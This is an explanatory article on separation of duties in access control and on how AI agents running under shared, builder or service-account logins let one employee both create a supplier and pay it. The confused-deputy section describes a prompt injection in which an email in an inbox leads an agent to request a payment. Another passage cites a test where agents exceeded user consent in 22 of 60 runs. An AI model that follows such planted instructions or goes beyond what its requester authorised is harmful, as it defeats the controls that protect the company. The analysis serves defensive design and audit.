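# Separation-of-duties conflicts when AI agents act through shared credentials and service accounts

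## What is separation of duties, and what does it assume about accounts?

Separation of duties, also called segregation of duties in accounting, is the rule that no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive process. In purchasing, for example, an employee who can both write and approve a purchase order can invent an order and keep the money. If different people handle the two steps, they would have to collude to commit the same fraud. Organisations mostly rely on business software to enforce the rule, and that software checks accounts rather than the people using them. This distinction matters little when every employee logs in under their own name, but it becomes important when an AI agent (software that uses a language model to choose and carry out operations in other systems) does the work of many employees through a single login.

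Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, say the rule aims to make fraud riskier. Two people can always collude, but a would-be thief has to involve somebody else, which makes exposure much more likely. The rule is also meant for honest mistakes. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wanted neither fraud nor major error to be possible without deliberate collusion. That is too strong for errors, because two careless people can let a mistake through without colluding, but the second person does provide another chance to notice it. Ferraiolo and colleagues add that the people who share a process should have different skills or divergent interests, so the second person has to be someone who might object.

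### Two keys and two people

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that separation of duties comes from accounting and financial workflow. Auditors have kept the rule since. GAO, the US federal audit office, still has a section on it in the 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, its guide for government bodies.

Computer security adopted separation of duties in two steps, beginning in 1975 with Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They listed eight design principles, including separation of privilege, which is based on the observation that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. They credit this observation to R. Needham in 1973. Separate individuals, organisations or programs can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Their examples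 are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command.

This principle requires two keys, but one person who has obtained both can open the lock alone, because the lock checks only the keys and not how many people hold them.

The second step came in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared commercial with military data security. Military policy dealt mostly with who may read a secret. Clark and Wilson wanted a company's records to keep matching the real things they describe, and in Simon and Zurko's account, separation of duties was one of their two main defences against fraud and error. They divided a process into steps and gave each step to a different person. They also suggested choosing the people at random, so that conspirators could end up on the same transaction only by chance.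 According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the organisers convened that workshop in October 1987 in response to Clark and Wilson's paper.

Clark and Wilson asked for duties to be divided among different people, but their model left much of the work to a security administrator, who had to keep track by hand of who could run which procedure. For example, they required that whoever certifies a procedure as sound may not run it, but the formal model did not record who the certifier was, so the administrator had to remember.

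### A company with three operations

A company's accounting system might offer three operations: create supplier, approve invoice and release payment. The company's one rule is that no person may both create a supplier and release a payment to it. Somebody who could do both could register a shell company and pay it, and the colleague who approves invoices would have little reason to question a bill from a supplier already on the books. Practitioners call a forbidden pair of operations like this a "toxic combination". The company therefore lets Alice create suppliers and Bob release payments, but lets neither do both.

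Microsoft's *Secure finance and operations apps*, the security guide to its business accounting software, gives almost the same example, in which a company might not want the same person to maintain supplier details, confirm that goods have arrived and process the payment. The software's standard set-up requires a different role assignment for each task.

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defines a permission as an approval to do a particular kind of thing to particular data. An example is approval to release payments from the company's main bank account. A role is a job function with a bundle of permissions attached. Alice has the role of supplier clerk and Bob that of payments clerk, and if Bob moves to another department, the administrator removes one role instead of hunting down each permission. An account is the entry under which a system recognises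 a login, and the administrator attaches roles to it. Alice and Bob each have one. A service account belongs to software, not a person. For example, a scanning program might use one to file incoming invoices overnight. The target system is the system where the operations take effect, in this case the accounting system.

Rules about forbidden combinations can be static or dynamic. A static rule limits which permissions a person may hold together. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a billing clerk may not also be an accounts receivable clerk. The software can check this when an administrator assigns a role, before anyone uses it. Static rules can also be looser than a ban on pairs. For example, an organisation might let a person hold two of its four purchasing roles but not three. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes the policy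 behind static rules, which is that having all the permissions for a sensitive task should take "the cooperation of at least a certain number of users". Working out which role exclusions guarantee that is itself a computational problem.

A dynamic rule lets a person hold both permissions but limits how they use them. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe a shop where the same employee may act as both cashier and cashier supervisor, but not at the same time. The supervisor approves corrections to an open cash drawer, so the employee must close the drawer and give up the cashier role before becoming supervisor. Another version applies the rule to each item rather than each session. In the supplier example, Bob could hold both permissions, and the software would block only his payments to suppliers he had created himself.

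The company's rule, read literally, is of this second kind, because it only forbids people from paying suppliers they created themselves. Keeping Alice's and Bob's permissions separate enforces it with a static rule that is stricter than necessary, but many companies do this because it is simple. Simon and Zurko thought static rules too rigid for real organisations, where people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. A dynamic rule, however, requires the software to keep a history of who did what to which item.

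### One account, one person

The "who" in that history is an account. When Alice logs in, the system matches her password to an account and looks up the roles attached to it. If she then tries to release a payment, the system blocks her because none of those roles includes the permission. A static rule compares the roles on one account with each other. A dynamic rule compares the account releasing the payment with the account recorded as having created the supplier. Both rules check only accounts and don't refer to Alice herself.

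The company wants a person-level check, which tests whether one person could perform the forbidden combination, or already has, through any account or agent. An account-level check gives the same answer as long as each person has exactly one account and each account belongs to exactly one person.

Sandhu and colleagues stated this assumption thirty years ago: "There must be a one-to-one correspondence between user identifiers and human beings." Without that correspondence, they warned, separation controls break down, and maintaining it depends on discipline outside the software. Their paper defines a user as a human being, as does the 2001 proposal from Ferraiolo and colleagues. Both mention that the concept could extend to intelligent autonomous agents, but leave them out for simplicity. The people who designed these models therefore knew about the assumption, but an administrator who ticks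 a box marked "segregation of duties" has no particular reason to think of it.

According to an analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, separation of duties "works because a human cannot approve their own request". That is true only if the software can tell when a request and its approval come from the same human.

The correspondence between people and accounts can fail in two directions. In the first, one person has several accounts. Suppose Alice gets a second login while she covers for a colleague in payments. Each account passes the static rule by itself, and no check covers the two together. The conditions for this failure already appear in the oldest literature. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the user, a person, from the principal, the entity to which a system grants authorizations. They advised that someone in charge of valuable data should have a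 second principal for everyday work, to prevent accidents. They also described a "buddy" rule, under which a change waits until another principal attempts the same change. An employee who follows the advice and has two principals can therefore satisfy the buddy rule alone. Simon and Zurko proposed grouping all the principals that belong to one user and applying the rules to the group, which would solve the problem at least in principle.

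The other failure occurs when several people use one account. Grouping does not help here, because the account belongs to no single person and a history that records only its name cannot show which of them acted. Sharing does not have to cause this problem. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for protection groups, which are principals that several individuals may use, but in their design each person first logged in with a personal identifier and carried the group's identifier alongside it, so every request could still be linked to a person. With an ordinary shared login, requests carry only the group's identifier.

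### From batch jobs to agents

Long before language models, companies had accounts that didn't fit the assumption that each account belongs to one person. A batch job is a program that runs on a schedule, such as a nightly run that sends approved payments to the bank. An integration account is the login one application uses to write to another, as when a procurement tool adds suppliers to the accounting system. Neither corresponds to a person. If a company lets the payment job and the procurement tool share a service account, that account can both add suppliers and send payments, a combination that separation of duties forbids.

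Such accounts also tend to be poorly supervised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they typically have long-lived credentials, which developers create and embed in configuration, and standing permissions that nobody reviews. It also cites surveys by the security company CyberArk that put machine identities at several dozen for every human one in a typical enterprise. By that count, the model that treats users as human beings fits only a small minority of the identities in use.

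There was nevertheless a reasonable case for tolerating them. A batch job performs the same operations in the same order every night. A developer wrote that sequence, a second person could review it before it went live, and a clerk can't make the job perform an extra step. Separation of duties then applies to the code instead of the transaction, much as Clark and Wilson wanted one person to certify a procedure and another to run it. Exempting a service account is defensible if somebody did review the program and it doesn't change afterward.

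An agent's behavior can change because it chooses its actions at runtime from inputs its developer never saw, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes. It can also delegate to other agents. Biometric Update's March 2026 news report, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, similarly distinguishes conventional automation scripts from systems that gather information, reason over it and act on several other systems. Existing identity technology can identify the calling program. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes this as necessary but not sufficient "when the caller decides its own actions".

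Suppose Alice asks an agent to "get the new caterer set up and paid by Friday." She has not named any operation in the accounting system. The agent may work out that the job takes three operations, and that the supplier has to exist before anyone can approve its invoice. Nobody reviewed this sequence beforehand, because it did not exist until she asked, and Bob's request an hour later will produce a different one. Reviewing the agent's code would not have revealed the sequence, because the code does not contain it.

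A nightly payment run has a developer and an operator, but nobody asks it for a particular payment. An agent's operations do have a requester, the person whose instruction led to them, and the company's rule is about that person's own permissions. A service account may not identify the requester. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists an agent's use of a service account that several people share, or that has no link to anyone, among the ways an organisation loses the link between an agent's action and someone accountable for it. If the company's agent uses such an account, the accounting system records the same name for a new supplier and for the payment to it, whether Alice and Bob each asked for their own part or Alice asked for both.

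## Whose identity does an agent act under?

A setting determines whether the accounting system records Alice, Bob or some third name. When a builder (the person who configures an agent) connects the agent to an application, they choose whether it will use the requester's login, the builder's login, or a service account that belongs to the agent. The last two are shared connections, meaning the agent uses the same stored login for everyone who runs it.

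Datadog's *Access and Authentication*, from the manual for its workflow automation tool, describes a "Run as" setting that gives each run of a workflow a single identity, which can be the workflow's owner, the person who started the run, or a service account. That identity determines what the run can read or change and whose name goes into the audit trail. New workflows run as their owner unless somebody changes the setting.

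Suppose Dana, who maintains the finance department's software, builds a purchasing agent for Alice and Bob, and Alice asks it to add a supplier.

| The agent uses | Login that reaches the accounting system | Permissions that apply | Name in the accounting system's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester's own login | Alice's | Alice's | Alice |
| The builder's login | Dana's | Dana's | Dana |
| A service account | The agent's | Whatever an administrator gave the account | The service account |

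If Bob had asked instead, only the first row would be different.

OpenAI's workspace agents, which a team builds and shares inside ChatGPT, offer only two options. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder picks either an "end-user account" or an "agent-owned account" for each app. With an end-user account, everyone who runs the agent logs in as themselves. An agent-owned account is a shared connection, so they don't have to log in. The name is a little misleading, because the connection may use a service account or the builder's personal account. OpenAI recommends a service account "when possible", but an auditor who sees only the words "agent-owned" can't tell whose permissions the agent has.

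### The requester's own login

Oracle gives an example from AI Agent Studio, its tool for building agents in Fusion business applications. A manager, John Smith, signs in and asks an agent for details of an employee who reports to him. The agent requests the employee's record using John's session, which carries his identity and roles. Fusion checks John's permissions, as it would if he opened the record himself, and returns only what a line manager may see. If he asks about somebody outside his part of the company, the agent can't get that record. A separate permission controls whether John may run the agent at all.

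Dynamics 365, the Microsoft accounting software from the earlier supplier example, similarly limits an agent to what the authenticated user's security role allows. This applies when the agent connects through the software's server for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to other systems. The agent can open forms, fill in fields and press buttons much as an employee would, but its menu searches return only the items open to that role, and the system rejects direct calls to anything else. The server also leaves out the form where administrators configure separation of duties, so an agent can't relax a rule there.

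The "authenticated user" doesn't have to be a person, though. Administrators can also give an agent its own identity and roles in Dynamics 365, and the software then checks those roles instead of the requester's. A buyer who hears that an agent "respects user permissions" should therefore ask whether that means the requester's permissions or the agent's own.

When an agent uses the requester's login, separation of duties works about as well as it did before, but the agent inherits any conflict the requester already has. Guthrie warns about this in *What to Know Before Deploying AI Agents in Dynamics 365*, an article for the consulting firm Protiviti, and adds that agents can carry out actions faster and more consistently than people. Guthrie also mentions "security by obscurity", where information has stayed private mostly because nobody knew where to look. Leftover permissions could go unused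 for the same reason. If Bob once worked in supplier set-up and nobody removed his old role, he may have forgotten that he can still create suppliers. An agent looking for a way to finish his task could find that permission.

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, describes a narrower version in its *Setup Considerations*. In this "delegate mode", an agent can do only what both the user's permissions and the agent's own list of allowed skills permit. If the agent has no payment skill, Bob can't use it to pay anyone, whatever roles he has. Workday also has an audit report with separate entries for "By User" and "On Behalf Of User". A log that contains only Alice's name doesn't show whether she added a supplier herself or an agent did it for her. Workday gets both names by exchanging the user's token for a delegated one, a technique related to the delegation tokens that a later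 section covers.

An application outside the agent's own platform may not receive the identity the agent runs under. In Datadog, the "Run as" identity determines which stored connections a workflow may use, and each connection can hold its own secret for logging in to an outside system. Suppose Alice and Bob both have access to one connection to the accounting system. Even if the workflow runs as whoever started it, the accounting system receives the same stored credential either way, so only Datadog's audit trail would show which of them it was. To know whose identity reaches the target system, an administrator has to check the connection as well as the workflow's setting.

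### The builder's login

Microsoft (2026) lists ten common misconfigurations in agents, mostly in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little or no code. One of them is "author authentication", in which an agent runs on its builder's personal login. Everyone then has the builder's permissions while using the agent. Microsoft warns that this "weakens separation of duties" and lets people do things their own accounts don't allow. It often happens by accident, when a builder tests the agent with their own login and then publishes it without changing the login.

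The risk depends on who builds the agent. Dana maintains the finance software, so she may well have more access than either Alice or Bob. The people best placed to build a useful finance agent will often be in her position.

People who can edit an agent may also gain its builder's access. Datadog notes that when a workflow runs as its owner, anyone who can edit it can access the same resources as the owner. OpenAI also lets several people edit one agent, and an editor can rewrite its instructions and publish the new version. OpenAI reserves some settings for the owner. For example, only the owner can add or update an agent's apps while it is active in Slack.

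Unlike the logs of an ordinary shared account, the agent's logs name a real person who may have had nothing to do with the transaction. A customer described this problem on Oracle's forum in April 2026 (*AI Agent Security and Access*). The customer's agent created and updated transactions on a schedule, and the "created_by" field on each one showed the name of whoever had built the agent. To get a neutral name there, the customer created a user called AI_AGENT and built the agent while logged in as that user. For this to work, AI_AGENT needed permission both to configure agents and to create transactions (*AI Agent Security and Access*, 2026). The log then showed a neutral name, but one account could now both change the agent's set-up and carry out its work.

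Emails can also trigger agents. According to Oracle, its agents can start work when a message reaches a monitored inbox, and they then run with the role permissions of the user who registered that email account. Oracle gives the example of an agent that onboards new suppliers. The sender may be outside the company, and the user whose permissions apply may not know that the email arrived. Oracle's general rule that every action carries the "running user's" token can still hold here, but the running user is not the person who made the request.

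The name in a log can change after a workflow is built. Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies, has an automation tool with shared connections. Okta says its system logs may show the user who created a connection or last reauthorised it, even if somebody else built the workflow. If Dana built the workflow and a colleague renews its expired login, later operations may appear under the colleague's name.

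### A service account for the agent

When the agent uses a service account, its work isn't attributed to Dana. An administrator can also choose permissions for the agent's job instead of giving it all of Dana's. If the purchasing agent only needs to add suppliers, its account doesn't need permission to pay them.

Administrators don't have to keep the account that narrow. In Datadog, someone who creates a service account for a workflow can give it any role they hold, and someone with permission to manage user access can give it any role in the organisation. Okta recommends a service account with Super Admin permissions for shared connections in its automation tool. That may be reasonable for software that administers logins, but it shows that OpenAI's two recommendations, to use a service account and to grant as little access as possible, are separate.

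As with any shared login, the accounting system's log doesn't show who made the request. The agent platform may keep its own record of who started each run, but a dynamic rule inside the accounting system can't use that record unless somebody connects the two systems. Later sections cover how to do this.

Workday calls work under an agent's own account "ambient mode" and intends it for background tasks with no user involved. An agent that also works for individual users, in what Workday calls delegate mode, must have a second account for that work, which keeps the two kinds of work separate in the log. Microsoft has also started issuing Copilot Studio agents their own identities. According to *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, only agents running in Teams currently use those identities all the way to the connected application.

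### Why builders share connections anyway

The requester's own login is usually the best choice for separation of duties. When an agent uses something else, it is often because it has no opportunity to ask for that login.

Before an OpenAI agent can work in a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, all of its apps must use shared connections, so a builder who chose end-user accounts has to switch them. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack can't pause a run while each person who calls on the agent logs in. Because the builder makes this choice for each of the agent's apps, adding Slack would seem to also change the login for people who use the same agent in ChatGPT. A company could probably avoid this by making a copy of the agent for Slack.

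Chat doesn't always have this limitation, but whether Alice can act under her own identity may depend on where she chats with the agent. In Teams, a Copilot Studio agent can show the user a login card and continue once they have signed in. Microsoft supports user sign-in for an agent's tools in Teams, in SharePoint and on a company's own website, but not in mobile apps or in channels that run through its Azure Bot Service.

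Scheduled runs are harder because no user is there to log in. Datadog allows a workflow to run as its initiator only if the trigger has an end user. Oracle's *Triggers* describes schedules that start a workflow without any user interaction, and Oracle lets builders with an extra scheduling permission run these workflows under a service account. OpenAI's agents can also start when another program calls them with an access token. One use OpenAI suggests for this is processing and routing "vendor, procurement, and approval requests", which is close to the work that separation of duties is meant to protect.

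Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* states that a Copilot Studio event trigger, which starts an agent when something happens in another system, can use only the builder's credentials, and that every action in an unattended run must use them too. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that builders see a warning about this before they publish. The requirement has started to loosen. A Microsoft notice, reposted by itelio, announced a public preview from 30 July 2026 of triggers that run in the background on end-user credentials. Existing triggers continue to work as before, so older agents may keep using their builders' logins for some time.

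Some applications don't have individual logins. A weather service might issue a single key to the whole company, and there is little need for more. Microsoft recommends builder authentication for low-risk lookups like this, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal code. A single key for everyone becomes a problem when the application can create suppliers.

Shared identities are also more convenient. A Datadog workflow that runs as its owner requires only the owner to have access to its connections, while one that runs as the initiator requires every user to have access to every connection. For a workflow with five connections and forty users, someone has to grant all that access, although Datadog allows grants to whole teams at once. Passing a user's identity from one product to another can take still more work. A shared login takes a few minutes to set up, but administrators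 who want to carry a user's identity from AI Agent Studio into Oracle's separate integration service have to generate a signing key, upload a certificate and configure an application on each side.

### Warnings and administrator controls

OpenAI warns that if a builder shares a personal account, other people may be able to trigger actions through it. It advises anyone who does this in Slack to use a trusted channel with only company employees and to limit what the connection can do. That advice keeps outsiders away, but the company's rule is about Alice and Bob, who are both employees.

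Administrators can grant separate permissions to run agents, build them, publish them, and publish them with agent-owned connections. OpenAI recommends giving the last permission only to people who understand the risk. But according to OpenAI's description, this permission covers both personal and shared logins. An administrator who grants it so that builders can use service accounts, as OpenAI advises, also lets them publish agents that run on the builders' own accounts.

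OpenAI's agents also ask for approval by default before they change anything in an app, though a builder can set this to "Never ask". Approval doesn't change the login, so the agent still uses the shared account to make an approved change in the accounting system.

In Copilot Studio, new tools use the requester's credentials by default, and a builder who switches to their own sees a warning. Both options are available unless an administrator removes one. Microsoft added a control that blocks builders' credentials and stored keys. It takes effect almost immediately on every agent in the affected environment (a separately managed workspace), and users then have to sign in to each connected service themselves. Microsoft planned the general release of this control for August 2026, and of a feature that detects overshared credentials for September.

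With the block on, agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because they have no stored login to use. Microsoft suggests applying the block in sensitive environments where people share agents. A company that also needs scheduled agents could keep them in a separate environment with the block turned off, but their shared logins would then need another safeguard.

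## How does a shared account let one person do what the rules forbid?

Suppose a purchasing agent has one service account that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, while Alice's own account can only create suppliers. Alice asks the agent to set up a new caterer and pay its invoice. The agent does both through the service account, including the approval and payment that Alice could not make herself. This caterer is real, but the agent would take the same steps for a shell company Alice had registered.

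### Alice's request, step by step

| Step | Information in the agent platform | Information in the accounting system |
|---|---|---|
| Alice signs in and makes her request | Her name, her wording and her permission to run the agent | Nothing yet |
| The agent creates the supplier | A "create supplier" call in a run that Alice started | The service account created the supplier and has permission to do so |
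| The agent approves the invoice | An "approve invoice" call in the same run | The service account approved a bill from a supplier already on file |
| The agent releases the payment | A "release payment" call in the same run | The service account paid the supplier and has permission to do so |

By the last step, the agent platform has recorded Alice's name next to all three operations, but it doesn't have the company's rule, which is in an accounting system that doesn't have her name. The colleague who normally approves invoices never sees this one. If the platform sends Alice a confirmation prompt before each change, she approves her own request.

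Since the agent platform has her name, it could in principle refuse the payment. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks whether a particular call is authorised, given its amount and recipient. Once Dana has put "release payment" on the agent's list of tools, a platform built this way will send Alice's payment through just as it would Bob's. Mellafe Zuvic proposes an extra check that compares the recipient with a list of approved accounts and the amount with a ceiling. That could stop some fraud, but the check doesn't consider who made the request, so it would still treat Alice's and Bob's requests the same way.

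Accounting software relies heavily on permissions. *Segregation of duties and access security*, from the Sage Intacct manual, describes permissions as the standard way to separate duties, whether an administrator grants them to individuals or through roles. The product can also require documents to follow an order, so that a sales invoice must refer to a sales order. An agent can meet such a requirement by doing the steps in order.

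Even so, an account-level check should have caught Alice's request. A static rule would have prevented Dana from giving one account both permissions, and a dynamic rule would have stopped the account from paying a supplier it had created. The payment can go through only if somebody has exempted the service account or the company applies its rules only to employees' accounts. Such exceptions are understandable, because the same check also reports conflicts that don't exist.

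In this example, the account had too many permissions and the accounting system didn't have Alice's name. Either problem can cause trouble on its own. A builder's login, a set of narrow agents or a process spread over several applications can also let one person complete a forbidden combination of tasks.

### One account with everyone's permissions

An agent can gradually gain all three permissions, even though nobody at the company holds them all. The agent first creates suppliers for Alice's team. Bob's team then wants it for payments, and an administrator adds that permission to the same account. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more than it meant to. Microsoft advises companies to analyse permissions together, because several "reasonable" roles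 can combine to allow a high-impact chain of actions.

The account ends up with every permission that any of its users needs, so each user can use all of them through the agent. Recording Alice's name next to each operation would help an auditor later, but it wouldn't stop the payment if the accounting system checked only the account's permissions.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this sort of problem a compositional authorization failure, in which every action passes its own check but the sequence breaks a policy. In one of their tests, an agent exceeded a user's consent in 22 of 60 runs by combining steps that were each allowed. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the combination eliminated the failures. The test was about privacy rather than payments, but Alice's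 request has the same structure, and checking each of her three operations more carefully on its own wouldn't reveal the conflict.

### Losing the requester's name

When Alice asks for both steps, the accounting system records them as the agent's work. Oracle warns that if an over-privileged technical account drops the requester's identity, the audit trail may show what happened but not whether the user was authorized to do it. Excessive access and missing attribution are separate faults, though, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) classifies them that way, drawing on five incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials.

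Separation of duties can fail even when the agent's account has very little access, if the system doesn't record who instructed the agent. Suppose the company uses a dynamic rule that lets Bob both create suppliers and release payments, but not pay a supplier he created. The agent's account can only create suppliers. Bob asks the agent to create one, then logs in himself and pays it. The accounting system compares the account that created the supplier with the account that paid it, and allows the payment because they differ.

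People could get around these rules through each other's accounts long before AI agents existed. *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008) describes a company where one treasurer must prepare each cheque and another must approve it. A treasurer can transfer the role to a clerk, for example when ill. A dishonest treasurer does so, and the clerk prepares a cheque made out to the treasurer, who then takes the role back and approves it. The software records two different users, so the rule appears to have worked.

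Wang and colleagues propose a test for systems that let users lend permissions. Any group that can complete a task by lending permissions among themselves must also be able to complete it without lending. The treasurer and clerk's case fails this test because the cheque needed two treasurers and the pair had only one treasurer's authority between them. Bob's case also fails if the agent counts as a loan of permissions to him, since he couldn't have created and paid the same supplier without it. Unlike the treasurer, who needed a dishonest clerk, Bob can do this without an accomplice.

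### Borrowing the builder's login

Suppose the agent runs on Dana's personal login. Dana may release payments but not create suppliers, so her account has no conflict of its own. Alice creates a supplier under her own name, then asks the agent to pay it. The accounting system records that Alice created the supplier and Dana paid it.

This may be harder to spot than the same transaction through a service account. An auditor who sees "purchasing agent" next to a payment has a reason to ask who requested it. Here the auditor sees two named employees with the right permissions, as in a properly separated transaction. If Dana's login can also create suppliers, Alice can do everything through the agent, but then an account-level check might show that Dana's login was used for both steps.

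Microsoft notes that a builder's login weakens separation of duties and also bypasses least privilege, the principle of giving each user only the access they need. Alice's case includes both problems. She can now release payments, which her job doesn't require, and she has used that access to pay a supplier she created.

The test from Wang and colleagues doesn't detect this conflict. Alice and Dana could always have created and paid a supplier together, so the pair can do nothing new. The test treats the lender as part of the group because it is meant to detect collusion. But Dana isn't colluding. When she published the agent, she lent it her login, and she may never have heard of the supplier.

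### Several narrow agents

The company might respond by splitting the purchasing agent into a supplier agent, whose account can only create suppliers, and a payments agent, whose account can only release payments. Both accounts satisfy the static rule, but if Alice is allowed to run both agents, she can ask one to add the caterer as a supplier and the other to pay it.

She may not have to run the payments agent herself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how an agent that lacks a permission can ask one that has it to act on its behalf. Language models are particularly susceptible to such requests because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

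*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how many participants an outcome requires by finding the smallest group that can bring it about. In its banking example, a case handler with direct access to payments can compensate a client alone, so the count is one. If the bank requires a separate payment reviewer, the count rises to two. If the bank instead adds another agent with the same access as the case handler, the count stays at one because either could pay the client alone.

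Chen and colleagues applied this measure to several coding tools, including OpenCode, whose planning mode restricts ordinary file editing. The planning mode could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode, because it could run commands or delegate to other agents, and each outcome still required only one participant. Stopping the supplier agent from making payments may achieve just as little if Alice can get the payment made another way.

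However, this measure isn't enough to establish separation of duties, because Chen and colleagues count agents as well as people. The supplier agent and the payments agent would count as two participants, but the company's rule is about people, and only Alice decided that the supplier should be created and paid.

### Steps in different applications

A company may create supplier records in a procurement tool and pay suppliers from its accounting system. Each application checks its own permissions and keeps its own history. If the procurement tool sends finished supplier records under an integration account's name, the accounting system cannot check whether the person who requested a supplier is also the person paying it.

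Personal logins may not be enough when the conflicting permissions are in separate applications. Alice might have both permissions because two administrators approved her access separately. Her name would then appear correctly in both logs, but a check on either application would cover only half of the combination. She could always have combined the permissions by logging in to both applications, but an agent connected to both lets her do it in one request, perhaps without realising that the job involves more than one system.

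Oracle similarly warns that conflicts can appear when an agent turns a process with several steps into one conversation, and gives supplier onboarding and payment approval as its example. When Alice had to find the payment screen herself and found she couldn't use it, she learned that someone else was supposed to do that step.

In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, an article for the consulting firm PwC, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe a technology company with agents in four business applications. When a sale closes, the agents record revenue, buy outside services and raise commissions. Each application's security team has approved its agent's permissions, and no agent has conflicting access. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 cases where the commission exceeded the deal's profit margin.

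The article doesn't name the company or provide evidence for the figures, so the story is best treated as an illustration. Unlike in Alice's case, nobody directs the whole chain. The company's problem was that no person reviewed the transaction from beginning to end, and checks inside each application couldn't replace that review.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on somebody else's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory contained the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one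 of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in that directory, but had no way to specify which authority to use for each file.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition with four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege because of that request. Alice's payment to the caterer meets all four. She can't release payments, the service account can, and the agent releases one because she asked.

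Bob's requests don't meet those conditions if he is allowed to both create suppliers and release payments. Suppose he asks the agent to create a supplier and later to pay it. He has the privilege for each operation, so the first condition fails both times. Only the combination breaks the company's rule. Checking each operation against the requester's own permissions would therefore stop Alice's payment but not Bob's. To stop Bob, the system would also have to look up who had asked for the supplier to be created.

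Discussions of confused deputies also tend to involve an attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" that an attacker can coerce into acting for their benefit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, but one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The payment service then receives a valid credential and can't detect that the payment goes beyond what the user wanted.

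Alice and Bob openly ask the agent for what they want, and the agent does it. They don't have to trick it, so a defence designed to detect outside instructions could work perfectly and still allow the forbidden combination.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) observes that the same action can be legitimate or not depending on who authorised it and why. It tests whether the agent is pursuing an allowed goal, whether each action serves that goal, whether instructions come from an authorised source, and whether information flows only where permissions allow. Bob's requests to create and pay a supplier could pass all four tests, because he is an authenticated user and the agent is doing what he asked. The requests would fail if the company had included its separation rule in the definition of an allowed goal, but someone would have to think to include it beforehand.

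### Conflicts that do not exist

The missing name can also make aEPermitted sequence look like a conflict. Alice asks the agent to create a supplier, and a week later Bob asks it to pay the supplier's invoice. Each has done their own job, as the company intended. But the accounting system shows the service account doing both steps, just as it would if Alice had requested both, so an account-level check reports a conflict either way.

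Pandey and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the harder problem of telling whether private information has influenced what an agent discloses. A safe agent and a leaky one can produce the same observation in a single run. A monitor that gets only that observation must either flag the safe agent or miss the leaky one, however intelligent it is. The missing fact in the supplier example is much simpler, since it is just the requester's name, which the agent platform may already have.

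False conflicts can outnumber real ones. If the agent creates and pays 200 suppliers in a year, and one person requested both steps in four of those cases, the account-level check reports 200 conflicts, of which 196 are false. If the check only produces a report, somebody has to investigate all 200, and the accounting system doesn't record who requested each step. If it blocks payments, the agent can't pay any of those suppliers.

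Exempting the service account is the quickest way to get work moving again, but it removes the four real conflicts from the report along with the 196 false ones. An administrator who has long exempted batch jobs may see this as routine. But an agent, unlike a batch job, has no fixed sequence of steps to review beforehand, so the exemption also covers requests that nobody has made yet.

A company could instead give the agent two service accounts, one for suppliers and one for payments. The check would then correctly report no conflict when Alice asks the agent to create a supplier and Bob asks it to pay that supplier. But it would also report no conflict when Alice asks for both. Switching from one account to two would change the check from always reporting a conflict to never reporting one, regardless of who made the requests.

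### Is it only excessive permission?

A security engineer might object that the agent simply has too much access, that this problem isn't specific to separation of duties, and that the company should take some of the access away. Sometimes this is right, for instance when only Alice's team uses the agent and nobody needs it to release payments.

But suppose the whole finance department uses the agent. Alice needs it to create suppliers, her colleague needs it to approve invoices, and Bob needs it to release payments. If an administrator removes any of the three permissions, someone's legitimate request will fail. The account has only the access its work requires, yet Alice can still ask the agent to add the caterer as a supplier and pay them.

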